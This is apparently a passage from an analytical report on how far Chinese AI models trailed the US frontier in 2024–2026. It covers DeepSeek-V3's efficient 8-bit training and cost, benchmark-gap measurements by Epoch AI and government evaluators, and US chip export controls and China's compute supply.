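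R1-Lite-Preview's results outside mathematics were less impressive. The same article reports that it was slightly ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview in competitive programming, but behind it in graduate-level science, logic puzzles and another set of programming tasks. The forum post *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* describes a user's tests of the model on its first day. The user found it worse than the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story, but as good as o1-preview at school competition mathematics, so its mathematics benchmark score was probably genuine. The user was also surprised that DeepSeek gave everyone 50 free messages a day, when OpenAI allowed paying customers 30 o1-preview messages a week.

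Alibaba reported that QwQ solved 50% of AIME problems and answered 65% of GPQA questions correctly. Since it had only 32.5 billion parameters, people could run it on a good personal computer. OODA Loop's *Alibaba releases an 'open' challenger to OpenAI's o1 reasoning model* calls it the first rival to o1 that anyone could download under a permissive licence. According to The Decoder, Alibaba had released only some of the model's components, so others could run it but not fully reproduce it.

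The ten weeks between the two releases may understate how far behind China was. OpenAI had worked on o1 before it launched the preview, and nobody outside the company could be sure for how long. It also had a stronger version that it did not release until 5 December. OpenAI had to find out whether the method worked at all, while DeepSeek and Alibaba could see from o1-preview that it did, which spared them much of that risk.

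### DeepSeek-V3 and training with 8-bit numbers

DeepSeek-V3 came out in the last days of December. The company compared it with its own earlier model, Alibaba's and two American ones. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V2 (May) | Qwen2.5-72B (September) | DeepSeek-V3 (December) | GPT-4o (May) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 35 | 49 | 59 | 50 | 65 |
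| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 5 | 23 | 39 | 9 | 16 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | — | 24 | 42 | 39 | 51 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 9 | 9 | 25 | 38 | 28 |

DeepSeek ran these tests itself, but anyone could check V3's results because the weights were public. V3 scored much higher than V2, released less than eight months earlier, on every test where both have a score. It beat GPT-4o on most benchmarks, though that version of GPT-4o was seven months old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's newest model, was still better at science questions and practical software work. The comparison did not include the full version of o1.

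V3's lead in mathematics came partly from the reasoning work. DeepSeek used an internal R1 model to write solutions, then trained V3 on the best of them. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. In an experiment with V2.5, a September update to V2, distillation from R1 raised the score on a set of 500 MATH problems from 75% to 83% and doubled the length of the answers.

The main novelty in V3's training was its use of 8-bit numbers. Developers usually train large models with 16-bit numbers. With 8 bits, a chip can in theory calculate twice as fast and the numbers take up half as much memory, but each number can have only 256 values. If a program scales a large table of numbers so that the biggest entry fits the 8-bit range, many of the small entries round to zero. These rounding errors can add up and ruin a training run.

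DeepSeek dealt with the problem in three ways. First, it scaled the numbers in small groups (128 at a time for the data passing through the model, and blocks of 128 by 128 for the weights), so an extreme value could affect only its own group. Second, when adding 8-bit products, it moved the partial sums to more precise circuits after every 128 products. It had found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when adding long series of these products, which led to errors of almost 2% in one test. Third, it kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, at higher precision.

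To check the method, DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each, with and without 8-bit numbers. The training error differed by less than 0.25%, which is within normal random variation. DeepSeek says it was the first to show that 8-bit training works for a model as large as V3.

The chips also had to exchange data, because the model's experts were spread over many machines. These exchanges took about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling program that does both at once, so the chips spend little time waiting.

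### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's report gives the chip time for each stage of V3's training and assumes that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

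DeepSeek's figures for the first stage of training are consistent with each other. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU hours, so 14.8 trillion took 2,664,000. That would have taken 54 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips, which agrees with its statement that the stage took less than two months.

A rough check also suggests that the reported hours are believable. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so V3 needed about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over the reported hours, that is about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, well within what an H800 can do. Epoch AI independently estimates that training took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations for V3 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. DeepSeek trained a better model than the original GPT-4 with about a sixth of the computation, 21 months later.

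DeepSeek states that the total excludes earlier research and all the experiments on designs, methods and data before the final run. The total also lists no cost for salaries or data collection, and it apparently excludes the training of the R1 model that wrote V3's practice solutions. The rental price is an assumption, and at $4 an hour the same run would cost $11.2 million. DeepSeek also needed access to 2,048 chips, which would cost over $60 million to buy at an illustrative $30,000 each.

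The figure is good evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 efficiently, but little evidence of how much money a Chinese company needed to get to that point. Many people nevertheless read it as the cost of building a competitor to OpenAI. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, called it a "joke of a budget", as Fortune (2026) recalled. Fortune described it as $5.6 million "worth of processors", which confuses two months' rent with the price of the machines. A fair comparison with an American model would require the cost of that model's final training run alone, which American companies rarely published.

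### Original work and fast following

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese publication in July 2024 that China's technology industry had spent thirty years making money and ignoring innovation, according to Fortune (2025). He wanted DeepSeek to be different, and some of its methods were new. These included compressed attention and the correction that spreads work evenly among experts. Training so large a model with 8-bit numbers was at least a first demonstration. Other parts had clear predecessors. Google researchers had built large mixture-of-experts models years before, and DeepSeek's contribution was to use more and smaller experts and to add shared ones. Wendy Chang, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, says in *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* that many of the ideas were not new, but that combining them in a leading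 model was "a remarkable feat".

DeepSeek's original work was on getting the same capabilities more cheaply. Chinese developers followed American ones in what their models could do. OpenAI showed a GPT-4-level chatbot, realistic video from text and long reasoning before any of them, and Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

It is uncertain whether more efficient methods help a follower overtake the leader. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could adopt them and apply them with many more chips. If everyone becomes equally efficient, the developer with the most computing power still has the advantage. But a company short of chips has the most to gain from methods that need fewer of them, and it may need only enough computing power to develop a dangerous ability, even if someone else developed it first.

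Fast following is a problem for any strategy that depends on a long lead, as Amodei's entente does. If competitors can rebuild a secret method within months of seeing that it works, secrecy protects a lead only briefly, and keeping the lead depends more on chips. This would have been a good argument for the export controls Amodei favored, but the clearest example of fast following came six weeks after he published his essay.

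## How far behind the US frontier were Chinese models?

DeepSeek announced its reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI's, but Chinese developers usually took longer to catch up. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 the best Chinese models have been seven months behind the US frontier on average. The delay shortened considerably during 2024. The first Chinese model to match the original GPT-4 came out in May, almost 14 months after GPT-4. In December, DeepSeek-V3 matched one of OpenAI's first reasoning models about three and a half months after that model's release. Whether China was gaining on the US is less clear, because US progress also sped up that year.

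### How Epoch AI measures the gap

Developers test their models on different benchmarks, so an average of published scores would favor those who picked easy ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. As the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability:

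expected score = sigmoid(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results. A model that does well on hard benchmarks therefore gets a high ECI even if nobody tested it on easy ones.

Epoch AI measures the gap on a given day by taking the ECI score of the best Chinese model available and finding how long ago the best US model last scored no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. Across all days since 2023, the mean gap was 7 months and the range was 4 to 14 months.

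The maximum lag, 420 days (almost 14 months), comes from DeepSeek-V2, which came out on 7 May 2024. Its ECI of 125.5 counts as equal to the 125.8 of GPT-4, which came out on 14 March 2023. Before V2, the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's table was 01.AI's Yi-34B, with 117.3.

The 14-month gap partly reflects how long GPT-4 stayed near the top. The gap would be much shorter if it were counted from the release of a clearly better US model. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with an ECI of 132.3, came out in February 2024, less than three months before V2, although Gemini's score is based on later versions.

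Comparing each leading Chinese model of 2024 with an earlier US model at about the same level gives these delays:

| Chinese model | Release | ECI | US model at about the same level | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7 May 2024 | 125.5 | GPT-4 (125.8) | 14 March 2023 | 13.8 months |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19 September 2024 | 129.3 | GPT-4o (128.5) | 13 May 2024 | 4.2 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 136.5 | o1-mini (136.4) | 12 September 2024 | 3.4 months |

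This pairing is cruder than Epoch AI's daily count, which is why the last figure is a little below Epoch AI's minimum.

The scores are approximate. V2's true ECI could plausibly be anywhere from 118 to 128. V3 shares its score of 136.5 with a March 2025 update, so the original December 2024 version would probably score somewhat lower. Scores also change when new test results come in. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6 in one version of the table and 146.5 in Epoch AI's later version, a change almost twice the difference that Epoch AI treats as a tie.

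### What people could measure in 2024

The ECI did not exist in 2024, so anyone measuring the gap had to compare benchmark scores in technical reports or look at votes on Chatbot Arena. These sources were enough for a rough version of the same count, which gave a delay of more than a year in July, five months on Chatbot Arena in October, and ten weeks for competition mathematics in November.

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, an annual survey of the field that appeared in April 2025, compared the best model from each country at the end of 2023 and the end of 2024. It gives the US lead in percentage points:

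| Benchmark | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU (university questions with images) | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 31.6 | 3.7 |

The AI Index also reports that the best US model's rating on Chatbot Arena was 9.26% higher than the best Chinese model's in January 2024, and 1.70% higher in February 2025. The second figure includes the effect of DeepSeek-R1, which was released in January 2025, so part of the narrowing happened that year.

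Win rates are easier to interpret than percentage differences in ratings, because the rating scale has no natural zero. Ratings on the site were mostly between 1,100 and 1,400, so a 9.26% gap is a little over 100 points and a 1.70% gap is about 23. At those gaps, voters would have preferred the US model about 65% of the time at the start of the period and 53% at the end.

By these measures, Chinese models had almost caught up by early 2025, but on Epoch AI's index the best ones were still several months behind throughout that year.

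### Why the measures disagree

One reason is that percentage gaps shrink when a benchmark becomes too easy. Suppose the odds that a US model solves a task are always three times those of a Chinese model. When the US model solves 50% of the tasks, the Chinese model solves 25%. As both improve, their scores rise to 90% and 75%, then to 99% and 97%. The US lead has fallen from 25 points to 2, but the US model's odds of solving a task are still three times as high.

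The AI Index probably reports a narrowing partly because leading models were close to the maximum score on MMLU, MATH and HumanEval by the end of 2024. They had more room to improve on MMMU, where the US kept an eight-point lead. Chinese models got much better in absolute terms, but near-equal scores on an easy test are weak evidence of equal ability.

The choice of tests can change the answer by months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the company's strongest model, in April 2026. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 was about as capable as US models from two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. These are some of the scores, in percent, next to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

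| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (school competition mathematics) | 96 | 96 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (faults in real software) | 74 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 46 | 79 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 44 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32 | 71 |

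V4 did worst on the tests that were still hard. Two of these tests are not public, so developers could not have trained on the questions. The hacking challenges are public, and the gap on them was just as wide. CAISI is part of the US government, which may like to see a US lead, but it chose its benchmarks before it knew the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly.

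Chinese models' scores may also drop more than Western models' on new questions. The blogger gleech compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school mathematics contest. A model that finished training in 2024 could not have learned from the 2025 questions. Human contestants did slightly better in 2025, so the newer contest was not harder for people. Chinese models lost 21% of their score on average, compared with 10% for Western models. DeepSeek-V3, for example, fell from 39% to 26%.

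The evidence for this is suggestive at best. A difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time if there were no real difference between the two groups. gleech also looked at results from two other groups of testers. Chinese models lost 19% and Western models 16% in one, and both lost about 11% in the other. Even if the effect is real, it doesn't prove that Chinese developers trained on the test questions, because some models cope less well with unfamiliar problems. In late 2025, gleech guessed that Chinese models were about twelve months behind, well above the usual estimates.

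Most estimates, including Epoch AI's, also look backwards, measuring how long ago the US reached China's current level. scaling01 contrasts this with a forward-looking gap, which is how long China will need to reach the current US level. The two are equal only if both countries progress at the same steady pace. At the end of 2024, the leading US model was the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released on 5 December and which has an ECI of 142.3. The first Chinese model in Epoch AI's table to come within a point of it is DeepSeek's May 2025 update to R1, released almost six months later. The forward-looking gap, which people could only forecast at the time, therefore turned out to be longer than the three and a half months by which V3 trailed o1-mini.

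Unreleased models also make the gap harder to measure. OpenAI announced its next reasoning model, o3, on 20 December 2024, six days before V3 came out, but did not release it until April 2025. The released version has an ECI of 146.8, ten points above V3, and no Chinese model had passed it in Epoch AI's data up to December 2025. Counting from the announcement instead of the release would make the US lead look much longer. Chinese companies may hold models back too, so outsiders cannot correct for unreleased models by adding a fixed number of months.

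### A shorter delay or a smaller distance?

The delay between a US model and its Chinese equal fell sharply in 2024. The distance between the two countries' best models, measured in ECI points, changed much less:

| Date | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Distance in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2024 | GPT-4 (125.8) | Yi-34B (117.3) | 8.5 |
| 25 July 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (132.3) | DeepSeek-V2 (125.5) | 6.8 |
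| 11 October 2024 | o1-mini (136.4) | Qwen2.5-72B (129.3) | 7.2 |
| 31 December 2024 | o1 (142.3) | DeepSeek-V3 (136.5) | 5.8 |
| 31 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (154.0) | Qwen3-Max (145.3) | 8.7 |

These are the highest scores that Epoch AI lists for models available on each date. Some models have no score, including the first version of GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023, which may have been better than GPT-4.

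The delay between two cars can shrink while the distance between them stays the same. If they are 50 metres apart and both travelling at 25 metres per second, the second car passes a bridge two seconds after the first. If both speed up to 50 metres per second and stay 50 metres apart, the second car passes the next bridge one second after the first.

The US frontier rose by about 7 points in the 16 months between GPT-4's release and July 2024, then by about 10 in the next five months, mostly because of reasoning models. Chinese developers also sped up. Over 2024 as a whole, the best Chinese model improved by about 19 points and the best US model by about 17.

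Chinese models may therefore have gained two or three points on the US frontier in 2024, but the uncertainty in the scores is larger than that. The data best fit a much shorter lag in time and, at most, a slightly smaller gap in points. The only clear catch-up was with GPT-4, which no Chinese developer had matched at the start of 2024. After that, the gap mostly stayed fairly steady as the frontier advanced, and by the end of 2025 Chinese models were about as many points behind as they had been two years earlier.

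The delay measures how long a US company can expect to be the only one with a new ability. The distance matters more than the delay if the two countries use their models against each other, because it measures how much better the best US model is at a given moment.

### The gap in 2025 and 2026

CAISI's tests in 2025 also found US models ahead. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, CAISI judged them worse than US models in performance, cost and security. In November, it rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading US models. Chinese progress had depended heavily on DeepSeek and Alibaba in 2024, but CAISI noted that a growing number of companies were now working at the country's frontier.

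The delay seems to have shortened again in 2026. Epoch AI finds that since January the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. This isn't a direct comparison of China and the US, but the two gaps are similar because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading US ones are closed.

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall ability as level with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking and other cyber tasks, it was level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Z.ai claimed that its programming ability fell between those of two newer Claude models. On PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and the newer of those two Claude models scored 61%.

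The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in cyber abilities. According to *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders (Clark, 2026), AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The lag was somewhat longer for simulated attacks that take many steps.

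Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July 2026. scaling01 estimates that it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, but only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. More than half of that index consists of agent tasks and short programming problems, where Chinese models are strong. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 projects from its trend lines that Chinese models will reach the same level in March 2027, 11 months later. The forecast assumes that the trend continues and uses an estimated score for Mythos.

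The US and British institutes jointly tested K3's cyber abilities (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In one test, K3 had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best US models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best US models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

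These are the main estimates of the delay for 2026:

| Source | What it compares | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber tasks | 4 months |
| Clark, reporting AISI's tests | Leading open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
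| scaling01 | Kimi K3, ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

Apart from the last row, the estimates range from four to eight months, close to the average since 2023. The lower estimates come from newer models or from cyber tests, so they do not show that China was catching up in every kind of task.

Press reports in 2026 often gave the gap as a percentage instead. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research company, put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3%. Later that month, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *Moonshot's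 Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

A month later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A model can trail by a small percentage and still be many months behind. In CAISI's tests that spring, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro was six percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on graduate-level science and eight months behind the US frontier overall.

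## How much computing power did Chinese developers have?

At the end of 2024, China had AI chips with roughly the computing power of 575,000 Nvidia H100s, which were then among the best chips for training AI. That figure is a sum of separate estimates, and the true number could be anywhere from about 450,000 to 1.2 million, mostly because nobody knows how many chips smugglers brought in. Even the low figure is over 200 times the size of the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3. But dozens of Chinese developers shared this supply, and US companies had several times as much computing power.

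### How the chip rules worked

To train a large model, a developer divides the work among thousands of chips, which must calculate quickly and also exchange results quickly. The first US rule covered only chips that were good at both. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a seller needed a licence to send a chip to China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also scored at least 4,800 on this measure:

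score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The A100, which Nvidia released in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992. Its data rate is exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The rule therefore covered it, and the Bureau intended to refuse most licence applications.

Nvidia responded with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the chips calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100, but Nvidia had slowed their links to other chips. They met only one of the two conditions for requiring a licence, so Nvidia could sell them without one.

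| Chip | Score | Data rate (gigabytes per second) | Licence needed since |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | October 2022 |
| A800 | about 5,000 | under 600 | October 2023 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | under 600 | October 2023 |
| H20 | about 2,370 | no longer tested | April 2025 |

In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the data-rate test. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that officials thought the China-only chips were nearly as good for training. Since then, any data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more has needed a licence. So has any that scores at least 1,600 and has a performance density of at least 5.92. Density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and it separates modern chips from older, less efficient ones. CSET thinks officials were worried that Chinese companies would buy weaker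 chips in larger numbers. Chips a little below these limits, such as those that score at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, qualify for a quicker licence.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. It has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, which gives a score of about 2,370, just short of 2,400. Neither rule limited how fast a chip could read its own memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 very fast memory.

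The 2023 rule also stopped Chinese companies from buying restricted chips for their data centres abroad. They could still rent the same chips from cloud companies, including American ones, and CSET expected the US government to address this the following year.

In December 2024, the US government restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor in an AI chip. Earlier rules had mainly restricted finished chips and chipmaking machines. The new rule made it harder for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to build them, but it came too late to affect any Chinese models released in 2024.

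### Four sources of chips

ChinaTalk compares different chips by dividing their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. An H20 counts as 0.15 H100-equivalents, and an Ascend 910B, Huawei's main chip in 2024, as about a third. These are estimates for the end of 2024:

| Source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile bought legally before the October 2023 rule | 438,000 | 218,000 |
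| Legal purchases in 2024, counted as H20s | about 1 million | 150,000 |
| Smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 (17,500 to 780,000) | 140,000 (17,500 to 780,000) |
| Ascend 910Bs that Huawei made in 2024 | 200,000 | 67,000 |
| Total | 1.8 million | 575,000 (about 450,000 to 1.2 million) |

The range in the last row reflects only uncertainty about smuggling. The total leaves out chips rented abroad, chips older than the A100, and chips from smaller Chinese designers.

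The stockpile figures come from Epoch AI's sales data, which ChinaTalk considers the most reliable part of its count because the sellers are public companies. Chinese customers bought about 198,000 A100s before October 2022, then 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before the rules changed. The A100 figure is the least certain because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide. ChinaTalk estimates that all legal purchases, including those after 2024, total 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000.

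The Bureau of Industry and Security defended the speed of its first rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), arguing that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and components. The flaw in that rule then gave them a year to stockpile H800s, which make up more than half of the first row of the table.

*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) estimates that China legally received about a million Nvidia chips in 2024, and describes most of them as H800s and H20s. Sales of the H800 had ended by then, so the table counts all of these chips as H20s. This fits ChinaTalk's figure of 1.5 million H20s sold by April 2025.

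The smuggling estimate has the widest range. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, bases its argument partly on China's long history of smuggling US technology and partly on the incentive to smuggle, since Nvidia's banned chips are better than anything Chinese buyers can get legally. It gives a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024. ChinaTalk reports the median and 90% range in the table. Such estimates come from simulations. Researchers choose a plausible range for each unknown, such as the size of a typical shipment, then have a computer draw random values many thousands of times to see how much the totals vary. The result depends heavily on the ranges they choose. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news of an alleged plot by executives of the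 server company Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

Blablová and Rahman think smugglers brought in only tens of thousands of high-performance chips. But a smuggled H100 does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast as a legally sold H20, so if the median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips is right, smuggling added almost as much computing power in 2024 as all legal sales.

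Huawei reportedly produced 200,000 chips, but the true number may be higher. SMIC, its Chinese manufacturer, reportedly got fewer than half of its chips to work, compared with 90% at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. But Huawei also seems to have used shell companies to get more than 2 million 910B processors from TSMC despite export controls, so it had a reserve that depended little on what Chinese factories could make.

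*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that China had reached 788 billion billion 16-bit operations per second by June 2025, according to data released at a Chinese industry conference. Dividing by the H100's speed gives about 800,000 H100-equivalents. This is compatible with the total in the table, which is for six months earlier, when China would have had less computing power.

### The American side

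In September 2024, the largest AI data centre in the world was Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's AI company had built in Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that it had 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, about a sixth of China's total. A Google site with 80,000 had been the largest the month before.

National totals are less precise. Epoch AI (2026) estimates who owns Nvidia's chips from the company's disclosures, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending, and counts all of Huawei's chips as owned by Chinese customers. Tao cites 2025 Epoch AI estimates that the US had about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%. Tao also cites a RAND estimate that the US advantage could be as much as tenfold in clusters of high-performance chips, which matter most for training.

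The difference in training runs was similar. According to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4, about twelve times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. For reasoning models, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and gives a speculative figure of 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1, ten times as many.

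### DeepSeek's chips and Liang's complaint

The cluster of 2,048 H800s is weak evidence of how many chips DeepSeek had in total. Training V3 took 2.79 million chip hours, equal to 318 chips working for a year. The cluster could have done the whole run six times in a year, so a single run would have left time for many experiments. DeepSeek could have trained V3 this way whether it owned little besides this cluster or ten times as much. It probably had more chips than this cluster, because it was also running a chatbot and a paid service for other companies' programmers, and AI developers usually use more computing power for experiments than for the final run.

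Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, wanted more computing power. In 2024, before DeepSeek was famous, he said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as quoted by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank that favours tighter export controls. Liang knew what his company had, so his remark is good evidence that the controls were limiting what DeepSeek could do, though not of how far behind they would keep it.

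### Were the controls working?

If Liang was right, one could conclude that the company leaders' warnings were overdone, because China had perhaps a fifth of US computing power, its best-known developer was short of chips, and US policy was already dealing with the threat. One could also conclude the opposite, because Chinese developers had learned from the shortage to use computing power more efficiently, so the controls had gained the US little time. DeepSeek-V3 can support either argument. The arguments are easier to judge if training, experiments and serving users are considered separately, because each uses computing power differently.

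V3 showed that efficiency could greatly reduce the computing power needed for a final training run. Such a run requires a large, well-connected cluster, but only for weeks or months. V3 was trained on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so it was not a test of the stricter rule introduced that year. With H20s, DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 chips instead of 2,048 to reach the same arithmetic speed, and coordinating them would have taken more effort. Chinese companies bought about a million H20s in 2024, so one of the larger ones could have assembled such a cluster. The controls made a model like V3 more expensive to train in China but could not prevent it.

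A shortage of chips is a bigger problem for experiments than for final training. Epoch AI finds that experiments take up most of the computing budget at AI companies, and that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, spend far more on them than on final training. A new method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and developers can only find out by trying it. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu together.

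Epoch AI considers three ways for a developer to make up for having a tenth of its rivals' computing power:

- It can invent better methods faster. Kyle Chan, in testimony to a House committee, described new forms of attention from DeepSeek and Moonshot that save computation and memory. But companies with more chips can test more ideas.
- It can copy. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But if a new training run takes three months, the leader has three months to move further ahead.
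- It can train on the outputs of stronger models. Epoch AI thinks this helps most and might cut the computation needed several times over. The benefit varies a lot between tasks. When DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, the saving was several-fold on graduate-level science and a factor of hundreds or more on competition mathematics.

Epoch AI concludes that all this together would probably not make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. Copying and distillation also require someone else to have built a better model first. They can keep a developer within a few months of the frontier, where Chinese developers were at the end of 2024, but they can't put it ahead.

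The controls had the least effect on serving models to users. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters and the stored keys and values from memory, so fast memory often matters more than fast arithmetic. According to ChinaTalk, the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at this work. The total of 575,000 H100-equivalents therefore understates Chinese companies' capacity to serve users. ByteDance and Tencent also planned to run finished models on Huawei chips and save their Nvidia chips for training, according to Blablová and Rahman. A developer that publishes its weights can also let other companies run its models. By 2026, data centres full of American chips were running Chinese models for customers (Bresnick 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*).

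Whether the export controls succeeded depends on their goal. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had called in September 2022 for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. The controls probably helped preserve a lead, mainly by limiting Chinese developers' experiments, but they did little to keep China from reaching the same level of ability a few months after the US. People who feared that China would overtake the US had reason to be reassured by the chip numbers in 2024, but those who feared what the Chinese government might do with a model as good as GPT-4 did not.

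### How the forecasts turned out

CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring only hundreds of restricted chips into China in 2023, or perhaps a few thousand, and expected larger operations to follow. Larger operations did follow. ChinaTalk's median estimate of smuggled computing power for 2025 is more than twice its median for 2024, with a 90% range of 176,000 to 565,000 H100-equivalents.

CSET had been right to point to rented chips. ChinaTalk estimates that by 2026 they had become China's largest source of computing power, providing about 1 million of its 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Both numbers are very uncertain, with ranges of 600,000 to 1.8 million for rented chips and 1.8 million to 4.8 million for the total. Renting and smuggling can also be hard to tell apart from outside. US officials investigated whether chips belonging to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing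 power to Chinese customers, had ended up in China. Megaspeed denies it (Croucher, 2026, *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*).

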